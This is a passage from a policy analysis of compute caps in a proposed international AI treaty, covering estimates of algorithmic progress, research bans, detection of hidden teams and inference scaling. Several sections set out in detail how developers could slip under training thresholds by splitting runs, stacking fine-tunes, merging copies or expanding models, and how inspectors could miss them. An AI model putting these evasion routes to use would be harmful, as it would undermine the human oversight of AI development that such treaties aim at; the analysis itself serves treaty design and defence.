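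Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, estimated a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He compared models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch's estimates of their training compute and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell by 16× a year. A mean of the lines, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives nearly 60×.

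The lines give very different rates. The compute needed for a score of 50 fell by 2.1× a year, and for a score of 45 by about 30,000× a year, though the line for 45 covers less than seven months of releases. Scher calls his work a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. He expected a 20× fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the mean fell to 44×, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thinks the method overestimates progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks and benchmark questions leak into the training data. Newer models also reason at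 length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. But he agrees that 3× is too low for what Scher set out to measure.

In September 2025, the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Shah also predicted that a year later, the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirteenth as much, with an 80 per cent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. If he was right, performance that took nearly four times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold in 2025 could be reached well below that threshold in 2026.

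Most of the gap between 3× and 60× comes from what each study measures. Ho and colleagues looked at pre-training alone. Scher's figures include post-training and describe catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has shown it. Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because a developer who follows can train on the leader's outputs and already knows that the capability is achievable.

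*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that algorithmic efficiency improves at a single yearly rate. Its experiments compare transformers with the LSTM, the type of network that language models used before. For the performance a transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP, all the tested improvements together reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a budget typical of 2023, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer alone reduces it by a factor of 352. That switch accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounts for most of the rest. On this account, a couple of old inventions saved more compute as budgets grew, which appeared in the fitted curves as a steady stream of new inventions.

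The research organisation Forethought concludes in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the gains in algorithmic efficiency would have looked much smaller if compute had not grown. A treaty would stop compute from growing, so efficiency under a cap might rise more slowly than any of the historical rates. The cap would not undo the gains already made, because both the Monitored Threshold and the Strict Threshold are far above the scale at which the transformer's advantage is small.

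### How fast a cap of 10^24 FLOP would erode

Suppose a treaty sets its cap at 10^24 FLOP and its parties want new models to stay as weak as that cap made them on the first day. The cap then has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. The time it takes to reach a lower figure is:

years = log(old cap ÷ new cap) ÷ log(yearly gain)

The parties reach a practical limit at 10^22 FLOP, because the MIRI draft leaves up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in about a week.

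| Yearly gain | Source | Cap after one year | Years until 10^23 | Years until 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 3.3 × 10^23 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6× | Epoch AI, December 2025 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16× | Scher, median | 6.3 × 10^22 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60× | Scher, weighted mean | 1.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The rates are uncertain, so the last column is too. It ranges from 2.8 to 7.8 years with the confidence interval of Ho and colleagues, and from about ten months to 6.6 years with Scher's 80 per cent interval. All these rates come from a field in which anyone may do research and investors fund it well. The MIRI draft restricts research to lower these rates, so the table shows what would happen if the restrictions failed or a treaty left them out.

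The right row depends on what the parties want to prevent. For superintelligence, the slower frontier rates seem the better guide, because no one has built it yet and a developer would have no stronger model to copy. The catch-up rates show how soon a small developer could match the large models of 2025 and 2026. Under a treaty, this catch-up would slow as developers matched the best existing models, because nobody would be allowed to train better ones. Developers would still gain those capabilities on hardware that no inspector monitors.

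Gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken the limit on unmonitored clusters as well as the cap. At present, 16 H100s would need two years to complete a training run at the Strict Threshold. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the parties could preserve that delay only by cutting the limit to 0.16 of an H100, about half the computing power of the most powerful gaming card that the American export rule exempts. Halving the limit to eight H100s, an option the drafters mention, would offset less than eight months of progress if efficiency triples each year. Scher and colleagues recognize that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

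Inspectors would struggle well before then. Koopmanschap and Barten examined which enforcement measures fail first as a violation takes less compute. They think states could keep control of declared chips even at low thresholds, though at a rising cost, because monitoring works chip by chip. Hidden chips get much harder to find. Satellites reliably spot sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, a site of that size could finish a run at the Strict Threshold in 28 hours. For smaller sites, inspectors already have to rely on sales records, building permits and informants, and these sites employ fewer people who might talk. Public records are also incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, and up to several million have no known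 owner.

### Lowering the cap

The obvious response to rising efficiency is to lower the cap, which Aguirre would leave to an agency. If efficiency rose 3× a year, the agency would have to cut his training cap from 10^27 FLOP to 10^26 in a little over two years. It would have to lower his speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s at the same time, or the shortest lawful time to reach the training cap would drop from 116 days to under 12. The agency would also have to act often. Under the 2023 treaty text, the parties meet at least once a year to review their thresholds. If they met only yearly, a cap would be three times too high by the next meeting, even on the lowest estimate in the table.

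Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body may test any model that a party trains within the limits, at its own facilities or in a monitored cluster. Its officials run the tests, and other parties get no access to the model. The results inform decisions about the training thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research. If models trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP begin to pass tests that used to require 10^24, the technical body has grounds to lower the cap. It can also look for better ways of prompting old models, which raise capability without further training.

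These tests would catch slow, general progress much better than a sudden jump. Declared runs may use only approved techniques, so the tested models will reflect what better data and familiar methods can achieve, but not a new algorithm developed in secret. The tests would also miss anything trained below the Monitored Threshold, where developers don't have to report their runs.

Once the technical body knows that the cap is too high, its Director-General can immediately lower it for thirty days. Either the United States or China can then block an extension, and the draft does not specify whether the Director-General may repeat the order. If repeat orders are allowed, one official could keep the cap low indefinitely against a government's wishes. Otherwise, either of the two governments could restore the higher cap for the benefit of its own firms by waiting thirty days and blocking the extension.

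A lower cap also comes too late for models that already exist. If a developer discovers that 5 × 10^23 FLOP is now enough to produce a dangerous capability, it has already trained a model that has it. The technical body can demand copies of a monitored model during training and halt the run if something looks worrying, but it can do neither below 10^22 FLOP. Lowering the cap therefore achieves less the more algorithmic progress has weakened it, and MIRI concluded that a treaty has to slow that progress.

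### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues describe a ban on research as controversial and normally a bad idea, but they defend it as necessary. Capability comes from both compute and algorithms, so a treaty that limits only compute lets capability grow through algorithms. They have three worries about continued research. The first is the steady gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3× a year, though this would give plenty of warning. The second is a jump like the transformer, worth about two years of ordinary progress, which could come with hardly any warning. The third is that a different approach to AI might succeed with far less compute than today's methods need, and a limit on compute would then give no protection.

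MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades. For the hundredfold margin between 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP to last twenty years, algorithmic efficiency could rise by no more than 26 per cent a year. A single advance as large as the transformer would use up over two-fifths of the margin. A research ban that halved the historical rate of progress would therefore fall far short. Even a ban that stopped nearly all ordinary progress could still fail because of one major advance.

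Article VIII(1)(a) of the draft restricts improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". (Other clauses of the article cover chips and decentralised training.) If the technical body classes a line of research as prohibited, paragraph 4 also forbids anyone to fund, teach, publish or supervise it. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by hiring a researcher in a second country to work on chips in a third. Research for a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

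The technical body's whitelist of approved techniques for runs above the Monitored Threshold helps enforce the ban. Inspectors don't have to prove that an unfamiliar method is dangerous, because it is forbidden until the body approves it. A new technique in a training run also suggests that someone has been doing restricted research. But the whitelist doesn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, and a state that trains in secret will not submit its code.

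Article IX describes how states would check on the researchers. Each party would assign a domestic agency to keep in touch with people who work close to the restricted areas, punish violations, and provide a secure channel for anyone who accidentally makes a forbidden discovery. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers, though the researcher's own government may supervise the conversation. They may also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The United States similarly stations two resident government inspectors at each of its nuclear power plants.

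Few other proposals go this far. Only two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, both with Scher as lead author, would monitor where researchers work.

### What counts as restricted

The wording of Article VIII(1)(a) leaves room for argument about how large an improvement must be to count as dramatic. A 10 per cent improvement is not dramatic, but one every month for a year compounds to 3.1×. Scher and colleagues put this kind of steady progress first among their worries, and the clause, read literally, might allow every step. A drafter could close this gap by setting a limit on the total improvement that a laboratory, or the whole field, makes over a year.

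Data raises a similar problem. Epoch AI suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better training data. Article II of the MIRI draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" broadly enough to include selecting and generating data, but Article VIII refers to "methods for training" instead, and a firm could argue that choosing better text is not a training method. Using the defined term in Article VIII would settle this, but the ban would then cover people who clean and filter text for a living, and there are many more of them than designers of new architectures.

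The exemption for applications also has an unclear boundary. A chemist who finds a faster way to train a protein model has done permitted work, but if the same method speeds up a language model, the chemist has also found something forbidden. Scher and colleagues leave such cases to a Research Controls division and do not claim that a treaty text can settle them in advance. The division would answer researchers' questions and move the boundaries as the field changes, much as an American agency decides from day to day what counts as a nuclear secret. This is probably the best a treaty could do, but it means that the division decides what the clause forbids, and that researchers near the boundary have to ask before they start.

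### Publication and free speech

The ban on publishing and teaching raises a constitutional question in the United States. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher relied chiefly on the precedent of nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private person comes up with it.

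After eighty years, courts still haven't settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before a higher court could rule. A similar dispute arose over cryptography, which the government treated as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. A researcher challenged the controls in *Bernstein v. United States*. That case never reached the Supreme Court either, though people often cite it as proof that computer code is protected speech. Scher calls the law ambiguous, but he thinks a research ban is only "a little crazy" because governments have already banned research in other fields.

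His other precedents are milder than the ban he proposes. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose or use an invention, but only after the inventor has applied for a patent. Export rules bar researchers from sharing certain findings with foreigners. At Asilomar in 1975, molecular biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid some dangerous experiments. In 2014, as Scher points out, the government paused only its own funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous. These cases are good evidence that governments can restrict what scientists disclose, but weaker evidence that they can stop people from working something out on their own computers. The closest precedents for that are the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which concern work that most scientists had no wish to do.

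Nuclear secrecy also began inside government laboratories, while firms and universities around the world already know how to train AI models. Scher and colleagues accept that this is a challenge, and say they cite precedents to show that such measures are feasible, without claiming that they will work. They suggest that governments begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to stay employed and within the law. Funding gives a government little influence over the largest AI companies, which pay for their own research. A ban on publication would do more, because other laboratories could no longer build on each new result. It is also the measure an American court would be most likely to strike down, which might leave the United States unable to keep its promise under paragraph 4.

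### Finding a small team

Even if the law holds up, someone still has to detect when a state breaks the ban. In his talk, Scher called detection one of the plan's weak points. He described the interviews, auditors and whistleblowers as a "kitchen sink approach" and was not sure they would work.

The case for optimism about restricting this research is that few people are involved. Scher and colleagues think that only a few hundred of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies are critical to progress. The head of one of Amazon's AI laboratories said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large budget. Governments could keep track of that many people and pay them well to do something else. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. But about 70,000 people attend the leading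 AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Interviews with well-known researchers won't uncover a gifted newcomer, and they will reveal even less about a secret project run by a state that supervises its own researchers' interviews.

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a project with many researchers and chips. They concede that a handful of people with ordinary hardware might develop a different approach to AI without anyone finding out. For such cases they count on whistleblowers, and the draft protects them from retaliation and offers them asylum.

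The ban on large runs makes secret research slower and less certain, but it doesn't prevent it. If the best improvements help mainly in large runs, as the evidence suggests, a team without a large cluster can't easily tell which of its ideas are good. But it could extrapolate from smaller experiments. Researchers produced the 352× estimate for the transformer this way, by measuring how fast each design improved with compute and then extending the curves. A hidden team could do the same on 16 H100s, and pass its best designs to a government that was prepared to leave the treaty and train them at full scale.

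### When AI systems do the research

Scher acknowledged in his talk that counting researchers helps only as long as people do the research. Once AI systems do most of it, he said, an inspector has to find out whether anyone is using a model to design better algorithms. Article VIII legally covers such work, because it obliges a state to prevent prohibited research by any entity, but compliance is harder to verify. An auditor who sits in on a laboratory's meetings would not see the research a model does outside them. The measures in Article VII mostly distinguish training from inference, and a model that designs an algorithm looks much like one that writes any other software.

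Scher and colleagues put this problem off in the MIRI draft because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They made that judgement in August 2025, and the draft does not require the parties to check whether it still holds when a treaty takes effect. They warn that each year of delay makes monitoring harder, perhaps impossible. A treaty could make the use of existing models for AI research a controlled activity from the start, with records of what the models were asked to do. Companies already screen some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough the screening is.

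Some critics who support international limits want to use the most capable AI that people can still control to find out how to make AI safe, and they fear that a research ban would hold back this work. The draft gives some grounds for this concern, since it lets the technical body approve large training runs for safety evaluations but does not list safety research among the work that Article VIII expressly permits. Much safety research could be restricted, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Scher and colleagues reply that a plan to automate safety research might succeed but requires trusting systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt, and they call it an irresponsible gamble. The main question is whether models strong enough to do the difficult parts of the research would still be safe to use. The critics think a period of careful,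 supervised use could settle this, but MIRI does not want to test it that way.

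## From 2023: splitting runs and stacking fine-tunes

A developer can also get around a compute cap by reporting one training run as several. Engineers routinely stop training, save the model's parameters to a file and resume from it a day or a month later, and the model learns as much as it would have without the break. A developer can therefore record a run of 10^24 FLOP as ten runs of 10^23 FLOP. If a treaty limits each run and nobody adds up the compute across runs, the limit barely constrains a developer who is willing to stop and restart.

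The problem dates back to the first compute thresholds. Executive Order 14110 did not say whether later fine-tuning counted towards its reporting threshold, and there was no settled practice for counting it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines such gaps in the order, the EU AI Act and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Two of the techniques it studies, fine-tuning and model expansion, let developers build on training they have already done.

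### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest way around a limit on training compute is to split one planned run into several and declare them separately. This lowers the compute reported in each declaration at almost no extra cost, without helping the model learn more.

Stacking means fine-tuning an existing model several times, with new data or a new aim each time. The result is harder to predict than with splitting, because a model that learns a new skill can lose some of an old one. But the developer can test the model after each round and use the results to choose the next one.

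In merging, a developer trains several copies of one model separately on different material, then combines them, for instance by averaging their parameters. The copies need to start from the same model because two models trained from scratch store similar knowledge in different places, and their average is usually useless. In 2022 Margaret Li and colleagues tested one such method, Branch-Train-Merge, on text from 64 fields such as law and science. Their combined model did as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times the compute. When they divided the text at random instead of by field, the method worked poorly. Their models were small by today's standards, so the result shows that such a saving is possible but doesn't reliably predict the saving for a frontier model.

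With model expansion, the developer adds untrained parameters to a small trained model, then trains the larger model. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained.

### What expansion saves

Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving from expansion at 20 to 76 per cent of training compute, depending on the technique. They took the range from experiments of 2022 to 2024, including these:

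| Method | Model trained | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Staged training (2022) | Language models | up to 22% |
| LiGO (2023) | GPT2-Medium | 22.5% |
| LiGO (2023) | BERT-Base | 44.7% |
| Mango (2023) | BERT-Base | 39.2% |
| Mango (2023) | GPT-Base | 59.9% |
| Mango (2023) | DeiT-B, an image model | 76.4% |
| Multi-level framework (2024) | Transformers | up to 51.6% |

The highest figure comes from an image model, and the best result for a language model in the table is about 60 per cent. The language models named in the table all have fewer than half a billion parameters, so the same percentages may not hold for a model a thousand times larger.

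If they did hold, a saving of 20 per cent would make 10^24 FLOP worth as much as 1.25 × 10^24 in an ordinary run. At 50 per cent it would be worth 2 × 10^24, and at 76 per cent about 4.2 × 10^24, roughly what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic progress at 3× a year, so these gains would equal between two and a half and sixteen months of progress. The gains would be useful, but a developer would get most of them only once.

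Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to match the saving. For a typical saving, the American threshold would fall from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 and the European one from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24. A cautious regulator could lower them to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24. The same adjustment would cut the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold to 5 × 10^23, or about 2 × 10^23 in the cautious version.

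A rule that added the small model's compute to the total would still leave the developer with nearly all of the saving. In one experiment they cite, the expanded model needed about half the compute of an ordinary run, and the small model it grew from had taken only 1 per cent of the total.

### When does fine-tuning count?

A law that counted all fine-tuning would be hard to administer. Pistillo and Villalobos note that at the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Most of it adjusted a model's behaviour or prepared it for a narrow task.

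They therefore looked for the smallest amount of further training that reliably makes a model better in general. Their starting point is a 2022 study of scaling laws, usually called the Chinchilla paper, in which a model's prediction error varies by about 1 per cent by chance. To be 95 per cent sure of a real improvement, one needs a fall of about 2 per cent. With the exponent of 0.15 that they take from the study, the compute needed for this is:

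new compute ÷ old compute = 0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer needs 14.4 per cent more compute, rounded up to 15 in the proposal. The proposal would count fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The words "in the aggregate" stop a developer from escaping the threshold through a series of small fine-tuning runs.

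The calculation's weak point is that it treats fine-tuning as additional pre-training. The paper notes exceptions, citing a method called UL2R that greatly improved models on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. Minerva, a 2022 Google model, became much better at mathematics after specialised training that took less than 10 per cent of the pre-training compute. These looked like special cases in 2022, before developers began to train models to reason.

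The rule was also meant to spare small developers. At the American threshold, 15 per cent of a training run costs over 15 million dollars, which few organisations can afford. At the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold, a whole run costs around a million dollars and 15 per cent of it would cost about 150,000, so a treaty using the same percentage would cover far more people.

### Post-training since reasoning models

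When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024 and trained to work through problems at length before answering, showed that the small remainder could raise a model's scores substantially. GPT-4o, probably the model underneath o1, scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 50 per cent on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. In its high setting, o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI thinks this reasoning training took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for extra pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

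Both figures about o1's training are guesses, since OpenAI has published neither the compute nor the base model. Some of the improvement comes from o1's longer answers, which use more compute at inference. Even so, o1 is a serious problem for the 15 per cent rule, which would not have counted its reasoning training.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, is a better documented case. DeepSeek made it by training the base version of DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning alone. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 training steps. Epoch AI reports that the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If pre-training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the MIRI draft, the reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

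That is six times the MIRI draft's Strict Post-training Threshold. But splitting the training into seven runs of about 1,150 steps each would have produced the same model while keeping each run below the threshold, at about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast can't last once reasoning training takes up most of the total, which Epoch expected to happen soon. In a separate analysis that year, its researchers estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training and probably started from a smaller base model. Epoch expected total compute to start growing again with the next generation. Still, the more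 capable of the two models had probably used less compute, which is a bad sign for any rule based only on the total.

### Ten runs under the MIRI draft

The training and post-training limits in Article IV(1) of the MIRI draft each apply to a single run, and neither Article IV nor the definitions in Article II include a rule for adding successive runs together. Article IV of the sister text has the same form.

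Suppose a firm takes a model from before the agreement and trains it ten times, using 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Article II(7) treats this as post-training, and each run stays under the limit of 10^23 FLOP. The ten runs total 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, ten times the post-training limit and just short of the Strict Threshold for a new model. If the firm started from DeepSeek-V3, it would have added a third to the model's original training compute and used about 1.6 times as much compute as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

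The definitions do stop a cruder version, in which a firm trains a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, stops, and continues with another 9 × 10^23. Article II(6) defines pre-training as "the training run by which an AI's parameters are initially optimized". If both halves belong to this initial optimisation, they are one run of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the Strict Threshold. If the second half comes after pre-training, it counts as post-training and is nine times the limit for that. The firm can stay within both limits only by keeping every run after the first below 10^23 FLOP, which makes splitting slow for new models but doesn't prevent it.

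Article II(5) also gives some support to a lawyer arguing that several rounds of training count as one run. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples include curriculum training, in which a model works through material in a planned order, and large searches that train many versions of a model to find the best settings. The draft treats each of these as one run, even though it has several stages or trials. The lawyer could argue by analogy that ten rounds a firm planned together at the start are also one run. The argument is much weaker if the firm tested its model after each round and only then decided whether to continue, and any firm can claim that it did this.

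It is weaker still if different firms carry out the rounds. One company fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result, a second in another country trains it further, and so on. Each firm has carried out one lawful run. Some of this already happens for ordinary reasons, so an inspector could not take it as a sign of bad faith.

Merging and expansion raise harder questions about the definitions. Averaging the parameters of two models takes a few operations per parameter and optimises nothing, so it is probably not a training run. Ten copies of a model could each receive 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP of training at the same time, and the draft has no limit for the model that combines them. A firm that expands an old model could claim that the result is a new model, not "an AI created before this Agreement". It could then use 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^23, while keeping the benefit of the old model's training.

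Reinforcement learning also makes it unclear where a training run begins and ends. Some of the compute is used for the model's attempts at its tasks, which on their own are inference. A separate reward model, which developers also train, often scores the attempts. Epoch AI points out that existing rules miss the compute used for reward models, although the quality of those models largely determines what reinforcement learning achieves. Under the MIRI draft, a reward model is a different AI with its own limits. An annex would have to specify whether training the reward model counts towards the total for the model it helps to train, and whether the attempts count too.

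### What still holds a stack back

All ten runs in the example exceed the Monitored Threshold, so the state must report each one, and an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it. The draft does not oblige either inspector to approve a run, so one who sees that the previous nine started from the same model can refuse the tenth. A firm would need both governments to ignore the total, and at least one of them will usually be its rival.

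The technical body can also trace a chain of runs by comparing the copy it demands at the end of one run with the starting point of the next. It can pause whole classes of training runs over worrying capabilities. It can also keep expansion off the list of approved techniques, which would rule it out for monitored runs without anyone having to calculate how much compute it saves.

The sister text is more vulnerable here, because a run counts as approved if inspectors do not respond to the report on it within 30 days. They can extend the period as often as they like, but they have to act each time, and a firm with dozens of small runs could give them a lot to track.

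The MIRI draft gives much weaker protection below 10^22 FLOP, because Article IV(3) allows such runs without oversight or approval. A hundred runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP again add up to nearly 10^24. On 10,000 H100s, at the speed the drafters assume, each run takes about 17 minutes and the whole series 28 hours. The chips would be in a declared facility, where Article VII provides for continuous monitoring of their use, so inspectors would see training going on all day. They could demand an explanation, and Article VII(3) requires the chips to be switched off if nobody can establish that their use is lawful. But the firm could truthfully answer that Article IV(3) permits each of the hundred runs, and the inspectors would then need a rule that prohibits the series as a whole.

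Outside declared facilities, time and memory limit what an owner can train. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about 72 days for one run of 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP and two years for ten, however the owner labels them. The 16 chips hold 1,280 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would fill about half of that at one byte each, and ordinary training stores several more numbers for every parameter. The owner would have to choose a smaller model or adjust only a small part of a large one.

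Merging weakens the time limit, because ten owners with 16 chips each could train ten copies side by side and finish in 72 days. Article V forbids owners to network small sets of chips into a large cluster, but it is doubtful that exchanging finished files at the end counts as networking. The merged model would probably be worse than one trained in ten successive runs, since no copy benefits from the others' training along the way.

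Article VIII(1)(b) restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV". This covers a new merging technique designed to evade the thresholds. It does little about existing methods of fine-tuning, averaging and expansion, because developers invented them for other reasons and can use them without further research.

The Director-General could use the emergency power to lower the Strict Post-training Threshold, but that would only force a firm to use more, smaller runs. A rule that adds up the runs' compute would change a definition, which the emergency power does not cover. Such a rule would be much easier to add to the text before anyone signs.

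### Rules that add runs up

Several laws and proposals already deal with further training, in quite different ways.

| Rule | How it treats further training | Adds up successive runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Silent | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Counts training before release towards 10^25 | Yes |
| SB 1047, vetoed | New covered model after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, if the original exceeded 10^26 | Unclear |
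| SB 53, California | Adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Counts fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute | Yes |
| MIRI draft | Prohibits a post-training run above 10^23 | No express rule |

The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under its preamble, this covers all methods meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning probably counts, though they find it unclear whether very small amounts do. They also see a gap in SB 1047, which counted fine-tuning only if the original model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could have started with a model trained with 10^25 operations and kept fine-tuning it without the bill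 ever counting the added compute.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines for firms that modify someone else's model. As a general guide, a firm takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3 that threshold is 10^24 FLOP, ten times what the MIRI draft allows. The Commission's limit is meant to spare thousands of small firms the paperwork, while MIRI's is meant to keep old models roughly as they are.

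California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has the clearest wording. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't avoid the threshold by stopping and restarting. But the law's duties fall only on a developer that has itself used, or means to use, that much compute, so a model that several firms train in turn could still escape them. That gap is tolerable in a law about safety plans and incident reports, but a treaty meant to prevent a model from being built needs to count all the compute used to train it, whichever firms used it.

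### What a treaty rule would need to say

In plain words, a clause for the MIRI draft could read:

1. A model's training compute is the sum of all training that went into its present parameters, whoever did it and however many runs it took.
2. A model that takes over parameters from another, by copying, enlarging or merging, also takes over that model's count. Training that merged models have in common counts once.
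3. For a model from before the agreement, the post-training limit applies to the sum of all training since the agreement took effect. An enlarged or merged version of such a model is still an old model.
4. Nobody needs permission until this sum, or the total for a new model, passes the Monitored Threshold. From then on every further run needs approval, and the report must name the starting model and its count so far.

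The fourth point keeps the burden on hobbyists small. Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so a hobbyist would have to do it about 20,000 times to reach 10^22. The point would also block the hundred 17-minute runs, since the second would already need approval.

Under this clause, a business that fine-tunes an old model every month with its latest data would eventually use up its allowance, even if the model never became more capable. The draft already allows exceptions, which could cover such cases, though somebody would have to examine each one. The clause also doesn't remove the saving from expansion. To address that, the parties would still need a lower threshold or a ban on the technique in monitored runs.

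The greatest difficulty is establishing a model's history. A firm that downloads a model may not know how much training earlier owners gave it, and a firm that does know has a reason to hide it. Fine-tuned parameters usually stay close to the original ones, so an inspector who has both files can often recognise the parent, but cannot tell how many operations it took to get from one to the other. The parties could presume that a model without records has used up its limit. The model could stay in use, but nobody could train it further until they had shown where it came from.

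## From 2024: spending compute on inference instead of training

A cap on the total compute used to train a model does not limit the compute used to run it. Developers who have used up their training allowance can still get better answers by letting the finished model use more compute on each problem. OpenAI built o1 around this idea and announced it in September 2024. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), reproduces the chart from the announcement, which shows that the model's score on a difficult mathematics test rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more compute per question. A cap on training compute would count the reinforcement learning but not the extra compute per question.

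### How a finished model can do more

The simplest method is to have the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and can build on or correct them. Each extra token requires the usual two operations per parameter, so ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as much compute.

A developer can also ask a model the same question many times and select the best answer. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent. The developer still has to recognise the right answer, by choosing the most common one or running a checker. Search programs waste less compute on bad attempts by scoring unfinished solutions and having the model continue only the promising ones.

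A model's results also depend on its harness, the ordinary software that stores the model's notes, shortens long histories and connects the model to tools such as a web browser. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a product that makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at programming without further training.

### What extra inference is worth

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied how much inference compute can substitute for training compute, before reasoning models existed. Ord summarises their work as showing that ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. The table applies this range to a model at the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. The last column assumes 8 billion parameters, an ordinary answer of a thousand tokens and the chip speed that Scher and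 colleagues assume for training.

| Inference per answer | Performs like a model trained with | Time on 16 H100s per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10^24 FLOP | 0.001 seconds |
| 10× | 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 0.01 seconds |
| 100× | 9 × 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | 0.1 seconds |
| 10,000× | 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP | 10 seconds |

Real times would be longer, perhaps by a factor of ten, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Ord's example falls within the last row. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference.

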